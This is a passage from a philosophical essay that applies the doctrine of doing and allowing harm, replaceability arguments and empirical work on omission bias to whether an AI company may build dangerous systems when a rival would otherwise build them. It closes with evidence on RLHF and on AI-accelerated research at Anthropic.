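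Shelly Kagan's objection applies even if Smith and Jones are equally bad. Rachels moves from one pair of cases to a conclusion about killing and letting die in general. That works only if a factor that matters in one case matters in every case, as it would if an act's moral status were a sum, with each factor adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Kagan questions whether it is a sum. If some factors multiply others, a factor can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another, just as doubling changes every number except zero. He also points out that the same method can yield the opposite result. If the killing seemed far worse in another equally well-matched pair, that pair would prove that killing is worse. Since both conclusions can't be true, a single pair cannot prove either. Kagan makes these objections although he is himself a critic of the doctrine.

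Woollard's boulder cases are a pair of this kind. Bob's own life is at stake in both. Most people think he may drive on to hospital and let the boulder kill Victor, but may not push the boulder onto Victor. Saving Bob's life seems to justify letting Victor die but not killing him.

Quinn thinks the bathtub case misleads people because Smith and Jones have no justification at all. He interprets the doctrine as a claim about what it takes to justify harm. On this reading, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. He draws an analogy with break-ins. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Quinn explains that blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right in question can be overridden.

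I think Quinn's reply succeeds against Rachels.

If nothing could justify what either man did, comparing their acts cannot show whether one kind of act is harder to justify than the other. Bob's choices are a better test because he has a good reason for what he does, and the question is how much that reason can justify.

### Clean hands

Some people defend the doctrine by arguing that a person who merely allows harm isn't involved in it. If A had never existed, B would still have built its system, and nobody could have held A responsible for the result. If A exists but does nothing, the same events happen, so it can seem that A is still not responsible.

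Bennett thinks that only "a muddle" could lead anyone to accept this. Unlike a company that doesn't exist, a company that could have prevented a catastrophe and decided not to has made a choice, and the catastrophe is partly a result of that choice. So if A could have stopped B, A cannot claim to have had nothing to do with what B's system did.

According to Bennett, killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid killing people than to save them, and it is worse to bring about a harm the easier it would have been to avoid. Where the difficulty is the same, he sees no moral difference. In an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Frances Howard-Snyder points out that saving is sometimes easier. Anyone can phone for an ambulance, but it can be very hard to keep hanging from a rope to avoid falling on and killing a child at the bottom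 of a well. In AI, too, it can be harder to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. A company might lose its whole business if it gave up its own system, but might be able to warn a rival about a fatal flaw by sending an email.

Bennett's argument refutes the idea that someone who allows harm is innocent of it, but the doctrine does not depend on that idea. Someone can be responsible for both the harm they do and the harm they allow, and still need a stronger reason to do harm than to allow it.

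Ingmar Persson objects that the doctrine makes people too concerned with their own conduct. He asks why someone should care especially about the rights they violate themselves, when other people's violations are just as serious for the victims. He sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in this attitude. A company that stayed out of AI to avoid doing harm itself, and took no interest in what B was doing, would fit his description.

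A defender can answer that A's reason for staying out concerns the people it would endanger, who have a claim against A that it not harm them. This helps, but Persson can reply that the people B endangers have the same claim against B. His complaint is strongest when other people die because someone refuses to do harm. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, raises a similar doubt about refusing to kill one person to save two. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than an entire human life. In Case 2, A's staying out would lead to 400 million more expected deaths. In Case 1 it would lead to no more, so it is hard to see who would be worse off because of A's self-indulgence.

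In Kamm's trolley case with five people on each track, the bystander can also avoid doing harm without increasing the number of deaths. Kamm used the case against Derek Parfit, who argued that the fact that a threat is heading towards one group of people is no reason not to redirect it towards another. Parfit's view cannot explain why the bystander must leave the trolley alone. Kamm concludes that when people may redirect a threat, they may do so despite the difference between harming and not aiding, not because there is no difference.

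Her example shows that most people's judgments fit the doctrine even when the outcomes are equally bad. It does not explain why those judgments are right, and Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone can. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, he imagines Maria, who must choose between her own life and Wilfred's. According to the doctrine, she may save herself if that means leaving Wilfred to die, but not if it means running him over. Wilfred cares about losing his life, his family and everything he loves, and he would give up nothing to be left to die rather than killed. Carlsmith asks why Maria should have to die for a distinction that makes no difference to Wilfred.

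Carlsmith thinks it is circular to reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, because killing Wilfred wrongs him more than letting him die only if the doctrine is already true. Carlsmith leaves room for what he calls pragmatic justifications, which appeal to the benefits of people living by a rule. One reader of his essay suggests that a rule against doing harm has such a benefit, because people who could justify harming others by pointing to an emergency would have a reason to create emergencies. This is a real worry about AI, because a company that speeds up the race also strengthens its own argument that the technology is coming anyway.

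### Whose body it is

Quinn tries to explain why the difference between killing and letting die matters to the victim. He imagines a person trapped on a road, whom rescuers could run over on their way to save other people, and supposes that morality draws no distinction between killing and letting die. The rescuers may then run him over if the others would gain more than he would lose, and may not if he would lose more than they would gain. Either way, his objection makes no difference. Quinn thinks that something belongs to a person only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others. He concludes that if morality draws no distinction, a person's body belongs to the community, which can use it wherever it does the most good.

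We can avoid this conclusion only if some of people's wishes about their own bodies take priority over other people's needs. Quinn argues that the right not to be harmed must take priority over the right to be helped, because the opposite priority would be incoherent.

Howard-Snyder replies that other ways of dividing up rights would do just as well. Children's rights could take priority over adults', or rights over the upper half of the body could take priority over rights over the lower half. These rules would be silly, but each would give people some say over their bodies. Quinn's argument therefore supports giving people some protection, but doesn't explain why that protection should depend on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

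Woollard tries to fill this gap by asking what belonging involves. A car would not be mine if other people could take it whenever they needed it, or if, as Blair quotes her saying, I had to check whether anyone needed it more before driving to work. So for something to belong to me, I need protection both from other people interfering with it and from having to hand it over whenever they could make better use of it.

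She then connects these protections to two kinds of imposition. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on him causally, because an unbroken series of substantial facts leads from what the driver does to the pedestrian's body. If morality required the driver to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger, the pedestrian's needs would make a claim on the driver's body and car, which Woollard calls normative imposition. The doctrine's rule against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and its permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. Rules about children or the upper half of the body would not give people this protection, so Woollard's argument supports the doctrine over such rules, which Howard-Snyder said Quinn's argument could not do.

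Woollard does not think people have a right to be kept safe from everything. If a rainstorm soaks me while you stand beside me with a spare umbrella, you have been unkind, but you have not interfered with my authority over my body. Strong enough reasons can override the protection against such interference, although it must not disappear whenever something important is at stake. People also have duties to help. Blair reports that, on Woollard's view, someone must save a drowning child even if it means breaking an arm, and must regularly give modest amounts to relieve poverty. So a company that stays out of AI may still have to spend money and effort on making its rivals' systems safer.

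A critic could accept all this but resist the conclusion by arguing that people's bodies are theirs only in a weaker sense, which gives them no more protection from being harmed than from being left to die. Woollard replies that people need both protections if morality is to reflect their relationship to their bodies. A committed consequentialist will not share that view of the relationship, but must then accept the unappealing conclusion that other people may use someone's body whenever this would do even slightly more good.

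Woollard's account also offers a partial answer to Carlsmith. Wilfred may have no preference between two ways of dying, but he has good reason to want a say over what other people do to his body. Carlsmith might call this a pragmatic reason, because it concerns the rules people live under rather than Wilfred's interests in this case. But Carlsmith says that the line between pragmatic and other justifications is blurry and that pragmatic ones need not be weaker.

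### What responsible agents have to accept

Samuel Scheffler tries to defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm without saying exactly where it lies. He starts from the practice of holding ourselves and each other to moral requirements. To hold myself to a requirement, I have to see myself as regulating my own conduct in response to reasons. Regulating my conduct is something I do, not something I merely allow to happen. So if I take morality seriously at all, I already accept a special responsibility for what I do.

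Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. If they required only that everyone bring about the best available outcome, people would have to regard themselves and others as instruments for producing good results. But holding people responsible also involves blaming them when they fail, and whether they deserve blame does not depend on whether blaming them would do any good. Scheffler therefore thinks that a morality that treats people purely as instruments conflicts with the practice of holding them responsible.

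Scheffler's argument is weakest in the step from regulating one's conduct to caring more about what one does than about what one allows. Bennett's reply to the argument from non-involvement applies here too. When Jones decides to watch his cousin drown, he is still regulating his conduct, though he does it badly. Someone could take full responsibility for all their choices without thinking that choices to act matter more than choices to stand by. Scheffler gives a good reason to reject the idea that people are just tools for producing outcomes, but it is less clear that he gives a reason to draw the line between doing and allowing.

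In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard argues that anyone who rejects consequentialism needs either the doctrine or a replacement for it. She says that even stating a nonconsequentialist theory requires distinguishing between respecting a value and promoting it. A replacement could draw the line elsewhere, but her argument implies that people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results cannot dismiss the doctrine and keep the rest of their view unchanged.

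### What the experiments show

All these arguments rely at some point on judgments about cases, which psychologists have given reasons to treat carefully. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for dealing with a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a plan that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group had the same options, described by how many would die instead of how many would be saved. Under the first plan 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain outcome, but in the second only 22% did.

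Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than they mind missing an equal gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this might account for the doctrine's appeal. Killing someone looks like inflicting a loss, while failing to save someone looks like withholding a gain. If rewording can make a loss look like a withheld gain, the judgments that support the doctrine may be unreliable. AI risk is easy to reword in the same way. In Case 2, A could say that it was cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, or that it was creating a 15% risk of killing everyone.

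Kamm answers with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes overrun the town, and a healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to drive over that person to save the five, even though they too would lose lives they now have. So aversion to losses cannot be the whole explanation. Kamm also argues that wording does not change who does harm, because the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. But she makes an exception for overdetermined harms, which would have happened anyway from another cause. That makes her answer less useful for Case 1, where B is ready to create an equal danger if A does not.

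Camilla Colombo takes a middle position, treating the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. She thinks it is reliable in ordinary cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. Human extinction caused by a company's software would be a very unusual case, so the rule may be less reliable there.

The effect of wording is probably smaller than the disease problem suggests. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by half a standard deviation on average. The estimate fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for journals' preference for publishing striking results.

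*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found that people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person judging the action would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62% of the time. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect survived most corrections for it. Jamison and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 people, according to *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

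Psychologists call this preference "omission bias", which presupposes that it is a mistake. The experiments show that people treat actions and omissions differently. Quinn and Rachels disagree about whether people are right to do so, and counting how many people do it will not answer that question. But experiments can show that a judgment responds to something irrelevant, such as wording, which is a reason to trust it less.

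The study by Cushman and colleagues raises another problem. If people are more inclined to say that someone did harm when they already disapprove of the behaviour, some of the apparent link between doing harm and acting wrongly comes from how they use the words. David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found something similar for end-of-life decisions. Cushman and his colleagues don't think this especially threatens the doctrine, because moral opinions also affect how people apply other concepts, including causation and intention. But it gives philosophers a reason to describe what physically happens in a case, as Woollard does with her boulders, before asking who did the harm.

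If Barry, Lindauer and Øverland are right that ordinary people treat enabling as a separate category, a company that enables its rivals to do harm should not expect people to judge it as they would a bystander. But someone who defends a simple division between doing and allowing harm can still say that people are confused about enabling, and the experiments cannot rule that out.

### What follows for company A

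Case 1 is an easy test for the doctrine because the risk is 20% either way, so even a slight extra reason against doing harm is enough to favour staying out. The strength of that reason matters only in Case 2, where it must be weighed against the lives that A could be expected to save by building.

For Quinn, the people A's system would endanger have a right against A that only a strong justification can override. A has no such justification, because building the system would make nobody safer. People also have a weaker claim to A's help against B, but in Case 1 A could help only by putting the same people in the same danger. A should therefore not build the system. Woollard would reach the same verdict because A would be imposing on people's bodies without their consent. She would add that A may still have to oppose B by other means, if that doesn't require too great a sacrifice.

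Scheffler's argument implies that A cannot treat building the system itself as interchangeable with B building it, because A has a special responsibility for what it does. He does not say how heavy that responsibility is. Rachels and Bennett would see nothing wrong in itself with A building the system, and Carlsmith's argument suggests the same. If the people at risk have no reason to care whether A's system or B's kills them, it is hard to say for whose sake A should refrain.

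This doubt is particularly strong in Case 1 because the same people are in danger either way. In Kamm's trolley case, by contrast, the five people on the side track are safe until the bystander turns the trolley towards them, so they have an obvious complaint. Case 1 is more like a version in which the side track rejoins the main line before the trolley reaches anyone, so that the same five people die whichever way it goes. Turning the trolley would then be pointless, but it would hardly wrong those five.

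But A is sending a trolley of its own, not just turning B's, and B calls off its trolley when it sees A's. If A's trolley kills the five, A has killed them, and it cannot tell their families that it was trying to make them safer. Kamm's own account of letting die gives A only part of an excuse. She thinks letting die has two features that can make it easier to justify than killing: the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help, and saving him would have meant interfering with the agent. In her view, a killing that shares both features is no worse than letting die. If B's system would have killed the same people, A's victims may lose no life that they would have had without A's help, so the first feature may be present. The second is missing, since A can avoid killing them by not building. How much of an excuse remains depends on how much it matters that B would have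 built.

Even if building is harder to justify than standing by, A is not necessarily more to blame than a company that stands by. On Quinn's view, blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, and in Case 1 the expected harm is the same. Suppose A builds because it believes that its system is safer than B's, and so thinks it is in Case 2. It is mistaken, and its building is unjustified, but it deserves much less blame than a company that knew the truth and built for the money. How much less depends on how carefully it checked. Now suppose that another company stays out of the race, discovers a fatal flaw in B's system, and keeps quiet because it wants B ruined. Like Jones beside the bath, it only allows the harm that follows, but that does not excuse it.

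The public may disagree. Yeung and colleagues found that people also favor omissions when assigning blame, so they might well condemn the sincere developer more than the silent one. But whether a company is justified in building does not depend on how people later judge its motives. When Anthropic accepts "full responsibility" for its actions, it accepts that others may blame it if things go wrong. Its justification for building has to be that doing so lowers the total risk, which is false in Case 1.

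## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Kamm's account leaves company A with part of an excuse in Case 1, because B would have put the same people in the same danger. AI developers make the point in plainer terms: if they don't build it, someone else will. This can serve as a premise in two different arguments. In one of them, A claims that its building makes no difference:

1. If A does not build its dangerous system, B will build one that is equally dangerous.
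2. Everyone therefore faces the same danger whether or not A builds.
3. An act that leaves nobody worse off is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for A to build.

The other is the risk-reduction argument, in which A claims that its building makes things better:

1. If A does not build its dangerous system, B will build a more dangerous one.
2. Everyone therefore faces less danger if A builds.
3. It is permissible to reduce the danger that everyone faces.
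4. So A may build.

Carlsmith thinks that only an argument of this kind could justify building such systems. But a company that cannot show that its system is safer than its rival's can easily switch to arguing that it is no more dangerous.

### The torturer and the assassin

The problem with the no-difference argument is its third premise. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way and at the same time, so Franz left the prisoner no worse off. Howard-Snyder thinks this "in no way diminishes" Franz's wrongdoing, and few people will disagree.

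Franz presumably wants to hurt his prisoner, whereas AI companies don't want a catastrophe. Suppose instead that Franz hates torture and tortures the prisoner only because he knows that Hans otherwise would. This makes him less vicious, but he is still torturing someone, and nobody suffers less because he does it. Hans could have made the same excuse by pointing to Franz. If the excuse were good for both of them, the prisoner would die under torture without anyone having done wrong.

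Howard-Snyder uses Franz to refute the theory that people do harm if it would not have happened without them, and allow it if it would have happened anyway. The theory works for simple drownings, but philosophers have had trouble spelling out "without them". Kagan gives a counterexample to reading it as "if they had never existed". A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so this reading implies that the king killed his brother, when he only let him die.

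If "without them" means that the person was somewhere else, the test implies that Franz merely allowed the torture, since Hans would have stepped in. Alan Donagan suggests imagining the person present but unable to act, perhaps asleep or in a trance. But Hans would also have stepped in if Franz were asleep. The remaining option is to change only the particular thing the person did, but Kagan points out that every case of allowing harm would then count as doing it.

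These tests all measure how much difference a person made. A backup can reduce that difference to nothing without changing how the victim died. If any of these tests were right, the fact that B was waiting would mean that A merely allowed everyone to die in Case 1, even though A's own system killed them.

Bennett's test has a similar fault. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Nearly everything else Sassan might have done would also have led to Victor's death, so under Bennett's test Sassan is only negatively responsible for it, even though he fired the bullet that killed Victor.

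Bennett replies that we should ask why Victor died from a bullet out of Sassan's gun, not just why he died. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have avoided a death from his gun, so the test now gives the right answer. But it does so only because the description of the harm includes who caused it, and Victor, like Carlsmith's Wilfred, might not care whose bullet it was.

Sassan could also have stopped Baxter, an option people tend to forget when they say that someone else would do it. A company that cites its rival usually compares building only with staying out and leaving the rival alone. It could also stay out and lobby for a law that binds the rival, or tell the public what it knows about the danger. These efforts might well fail, but the company is assuming that they would.

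### Harming together

Jonathan Glover discusses excuses of this sort in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each does harm. Suppose instead that every plate holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from each plate. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which is as much harm in total as taking one villager's whole lunch.

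Glover's example is a good answer to people who say that their part in AI is too small to matter. If ten thousand people contribute equally to a 5% risk of killing 8 billion, each one's share is 40,000 expected deaths. The example is a weaker answer to people who say that someone would replace them, because leaving a bean behind helps the villager only if no other bandit would take it. Glover, who was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, thought that the objection to doing what someone else would otherwise do had to come from further effects, such as encouraging other people to join in.

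Derek Parfit raised a different objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes nobody worse off. He limits the guilty group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes X and Y but not a passer-by.

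This fits an industry in which several companies are building dangerous systems at once. Each may be right that holding back alone would save nobody, but they may still be wrong to build, because they could all have held back. It fits Case 1 less well, since B drops out and never releases anything. But A can do harm alone in that case, because it releases the only system.

Parfit's principle is less useful to a company that wants to hold back but knows its rival won't. A and B ought to stop together, but A cannot decide for B. If B will certainly build something worse, A may still have reason to build, but it has to show that its participation does some good.

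### George, Jim and the petrochemical engineer

One of Bernard Williams's best-known examples concerns a man in roughly this position. George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the research along faster. By accepting, George would slow the research and feed his children. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, would have to tell George to accept, and he doubted that they were right. George has built his life partly on his opposition to such weapons, and Williams thought that he would lose his integrity by working on them.

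In Williams's example, a traveller named Jim comes across a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it, because the man he shoots would have died anyway and nineteen others will live, but he objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses the case of Jim to defend taking morally controversial jobs in order to do good. His first example is Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of only one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie instead becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. The company's emissions harm everyone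 a little, but another engineer would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. MacAskill thinks that even the people whom climate change hurts most would ask her to take it, if they were well informed.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but thinks many apparent conflicts of integrity rest on a mistake. A campaigner may have come to loathe petrochemical companies because she cares about the climate. If working for one would help the climate more, her deeper commitment favours taking the job. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated so that he could support Karl Marx's research. A safety researcher who joins an AI company could describe the decision the same way. But integrity concerns what the work does to the researcher, and the people whom the company's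 system might kill have a separate complaint.

MacAskill replies to that complaint that the engineer leaves nobody worse off. But Franz leaves his prisoner no worse off either, and the prisoner still has a complaint against him. MacAskill's subtraction measures how much difference the engineer makes but leaves out who does the harm. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes a related temptation in careers like Sophie's, where people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money, while responsibility for the harm is shared and feels less personal.

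MacAskill could fairly reply that Franz does nobody any good, whereas Sophie, like Jim, does. The fact that someone else would have caused the same harm is not an excuse by itself, but it can be part of a justification if taking part also protects people who would otherwise have died. Jim has such a justification, but Franz and a company in Case 1 do not, because they protect nobody. In Case 2 the company is more like Jim, although he knows exactly whom he will save and A has only probabilities.

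The analogy works best for human extinction, because A's system and B's would threaten the same people. Smaller disasters may have different victims. If A's model helps someone attack one hospital, and B's would have helped someone attack another, the patients in the first hospital are worse off because of A's model. MacAskill recognises this problem in financial speculation, where one trader's bets hurt different people from another's. He thinks the job may still be a good choice if the trader does less harm than a replacement would have done, or if she gives away enough to do much more good than harm. Doing slightly more good than harm is not enough. He says it would not seem right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians, even as a side effect, to save 101 others.

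MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who used the profits from his factories, which supplied the German army, to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it, and MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to harmful careers to explain why. Part of the explanation is that Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, so the army got less from him than it would have got from someone else. An AI company whose influence depends on being in the lead, as Amodei says Anthropic's does, can't follow his example because it has to be good at making the dangerous product.

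Even MacAskill does not think that replaceability justifies every job. He sets aside "reprehensible" careers, such as those of a hit man or a concentration camp guard, because few morally sensitive people could bring themselves to do such work and because there are much stronger moral reasons against it that don't depend on its results. But a guard who was slightly less brutal than his replacement would leave every prisoner better off, which is the same condition that is supposed to justify the engineer's work. MacAskill can add that the guard intends to hurt people and the engineer does not. AI developers don't intend to hurt people either, so they are closer to the engineer. But if the argument needs this distinction, then a benefit to all the victims is not enough by itself to justify a job.

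### Broken norms

The camp guard also troubles Scott Alexander. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he tries to work out which moral rules should hold regardless of results. People worried about AI disagree about whether to help the least irresponsible company win the race or to campaign for a pause. Some of the campaigners suspect that supporting any company in the race breaks a moral rule, even if it does some good.

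Alexander starts with the example of assassination, where someone might correctly foresee that killing a bad leader would save many lives. But far more people think they can foresee such things than can, and if they all acted on their forecasts, every leader would face constant attempts. So even the person who is right should refrain. The same worry applies to a company that joins the AI race because it expects to be more careful than the others, since its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

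A simple way to generalise the point is to forbid whatever would be bad if everyone did it. Alexander rejects this because it can demand unilateral disarmament. The world would be better off if no country had an army, but Ukraine would be foolish to disarm alone. He then considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. That rule is too weak because plenty of people already spread misinformation online, so it would let him mislead his own readers for a good cause.

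Alexander's final proposal is to avoid anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed so badly that complying means playing "cooperate" while an enemy plays "defect". In game theory, a player who cooperates with a defector gets exploited. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because its enemies will certainly keep theirs, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' lies don't doom him if he stays honest. He admits he cannot say how much someone must stand to lose before the exception applies.

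Alexander tentatively concludes that supporting the more responsible AI companies is not forbidden. He says the norm against supporting AI companies is already thoroughly broken, since they have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. But he notices that the same reasoning would justify taking a job as a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. He thinks that someone refusing the job would have to act as if everyone else would refuse too, even knowing that they won't. He does not see how to require that of the guard without also requiring Ukraine to disarm.

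Alexander may be able to avoid this problem, because his proposal applies only when others break a norm and complying with it would leave a person at their mercy. Ukraine meets the second condition, but someone who turns down the guard's job is in no danger from the person who takes it. If we read the proposal strictly, it does not excuse the guard, and Alexander has conceded more than he needed to.

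However, the strict reading makes this argument harder for AI companies to use. If A stays out, it loses the race and perhaps its business, which is not comparable to losing a war. A can reply that it is protecting everyone else from B. But an army protects its own people by threatening others, whereas A's system threatens the same people it is meant to protect. Although the norm against supporting AI companies may be impossible to restore, a norm against building the most dangerous systems would need the agreement of far fewer people.

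### How certain the replacement is

Everything so far assumes that B really would build. In practice A can only estimate how likely this is. Call that probability *q*. In Case 2, A's system carries a 15% risk and B's would have carried 20%, so A's building changes the total risk by

15% − (*q* × 20%).

| Chance that B would have built | Risk if A stays out | Risk if A builds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
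| 100% | 20% | 15% | 5 points lower |
| 75% | 15% | 15% | none |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 5 points higher |
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15 points higher |

A's building makes people safer only if A is more than 75% sure that B would otherwise build. In Case 1, where the two systems are equally dangerous, A's building adds risk unless B would certainly have built anyway. If the chance that B would have built is 90%, A adds two percentage points of risk, or 160 million expected deaths. In Case 3, where B builds whenever A does and the total risk is then 17%, A needs to be more than 85% sure.

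The argument also depends on when B would build. Suppose B would certainly build, but a year later than A, and a year of safety research would cut the risk from B's system by two percentage points. If A stayed out, the risk would then be 18%, and A's advantage in Case 2 would shrink from five points to three. At the same rate, a delay of two and a half years would eliminate the advantage.

Comparing A with a single rival also leaves out what the rival's staff and investors do next. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement, because the person who would have had the job takes another one and displaces someone else, which sets off a chain of replacements. Similarly, if B drops out, its engineers and investors may go to company C, in which case the simple comparison credits A with removing a danger that has only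 moved. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had promoted the idea of replaceability, warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that a claim to have little impact because of replaceability needed much more detailed analysis.

### Whether careful developers have sped up AI

The best-documented older dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned about safety developed RLHF for modern AI systems, and Amodei co-wrote their 2017 paper. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, critics asked whether this safety work had mainly made AI more profitable.

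Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One critic replied there that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic attributed this mostly to RLHF, because no lab focused on capabilities had built a similar training process in a year and a half, unless one counted Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well. He said the public would eventually have discovered how capable language models were, so replaceability was "a huge correction term", and it made more sense to ask how much sooner the investment had come.

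Christiano and his critic disagreed less once they estimated how much ChatGPT's release had sped up advanced AI. Christiano estimated that without the release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. His critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the investment it attracted would go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment did. These are guesses, but even the low ones matter. If a year's delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, a week's delay would prevent about 3 million expected deaths, and a sixteen-week delay about 49 million.

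Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good without the earlier research. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. This is a serious problem for the argument from replaceability, because if the people waiting to replace one careful developer are other careful developers who all reason the same way, each may be replaceable even though the group is not. Christiano thought the better argument against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all.

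The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney. It apparently used the next-best training method, and it behaved so erratically that the critic doubted it could be a viable product. If the critic was right, RLHF was harder to replace than Christiano thought. But Microsoft was already selling a rival chatbot by then, so even an inferior substitute was enough to keep the race going.

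More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on staff interviews and about eleven weeks of studying the company's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

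METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

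The assessment shows that a safety-motivated developer is advancing AI quickly, but not that the world has more advanced AI because Anthropic exists. METR compared the company with its own past, not with a world in which its staff had done something else. Perhaps OpenAI would have hired them and made the same progress. Nobody can observe that world, but the assessment contains some clues about it.

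How easily a rival could take Anthropic's place depends partly on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it takes to double overall progress, which comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the current speed-up at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. So a rival could not easily take Anthropic's place unless it had comparable AI, which might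 speed up its research just as much.

Anthropic's redactions also suggest that it is at least somewhat ahead of what others would have done. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That makes sense only if rivals don't already have the information and would take some time to find it. The secrecy also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company is not sharing its discoveries with less careful companies, though it can still speed them up by frightening them.

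The assessment also suggests that companies may know little about each other. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed outsiders misjudged Anthropic by this much, Anthropic could be just as wrong about its rivals, and its estimate of *q* depends on what they are doing.

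The evidence makes it likely that safety-motivated developers have brought some advances forward, by weeks or months in the case of ChatGPT. With so many well-funded companies in the field, developers can reasonably say that someone else would eventually build powerful AI, but they have much less reason to say that someone else would have built the same thing at the same time.

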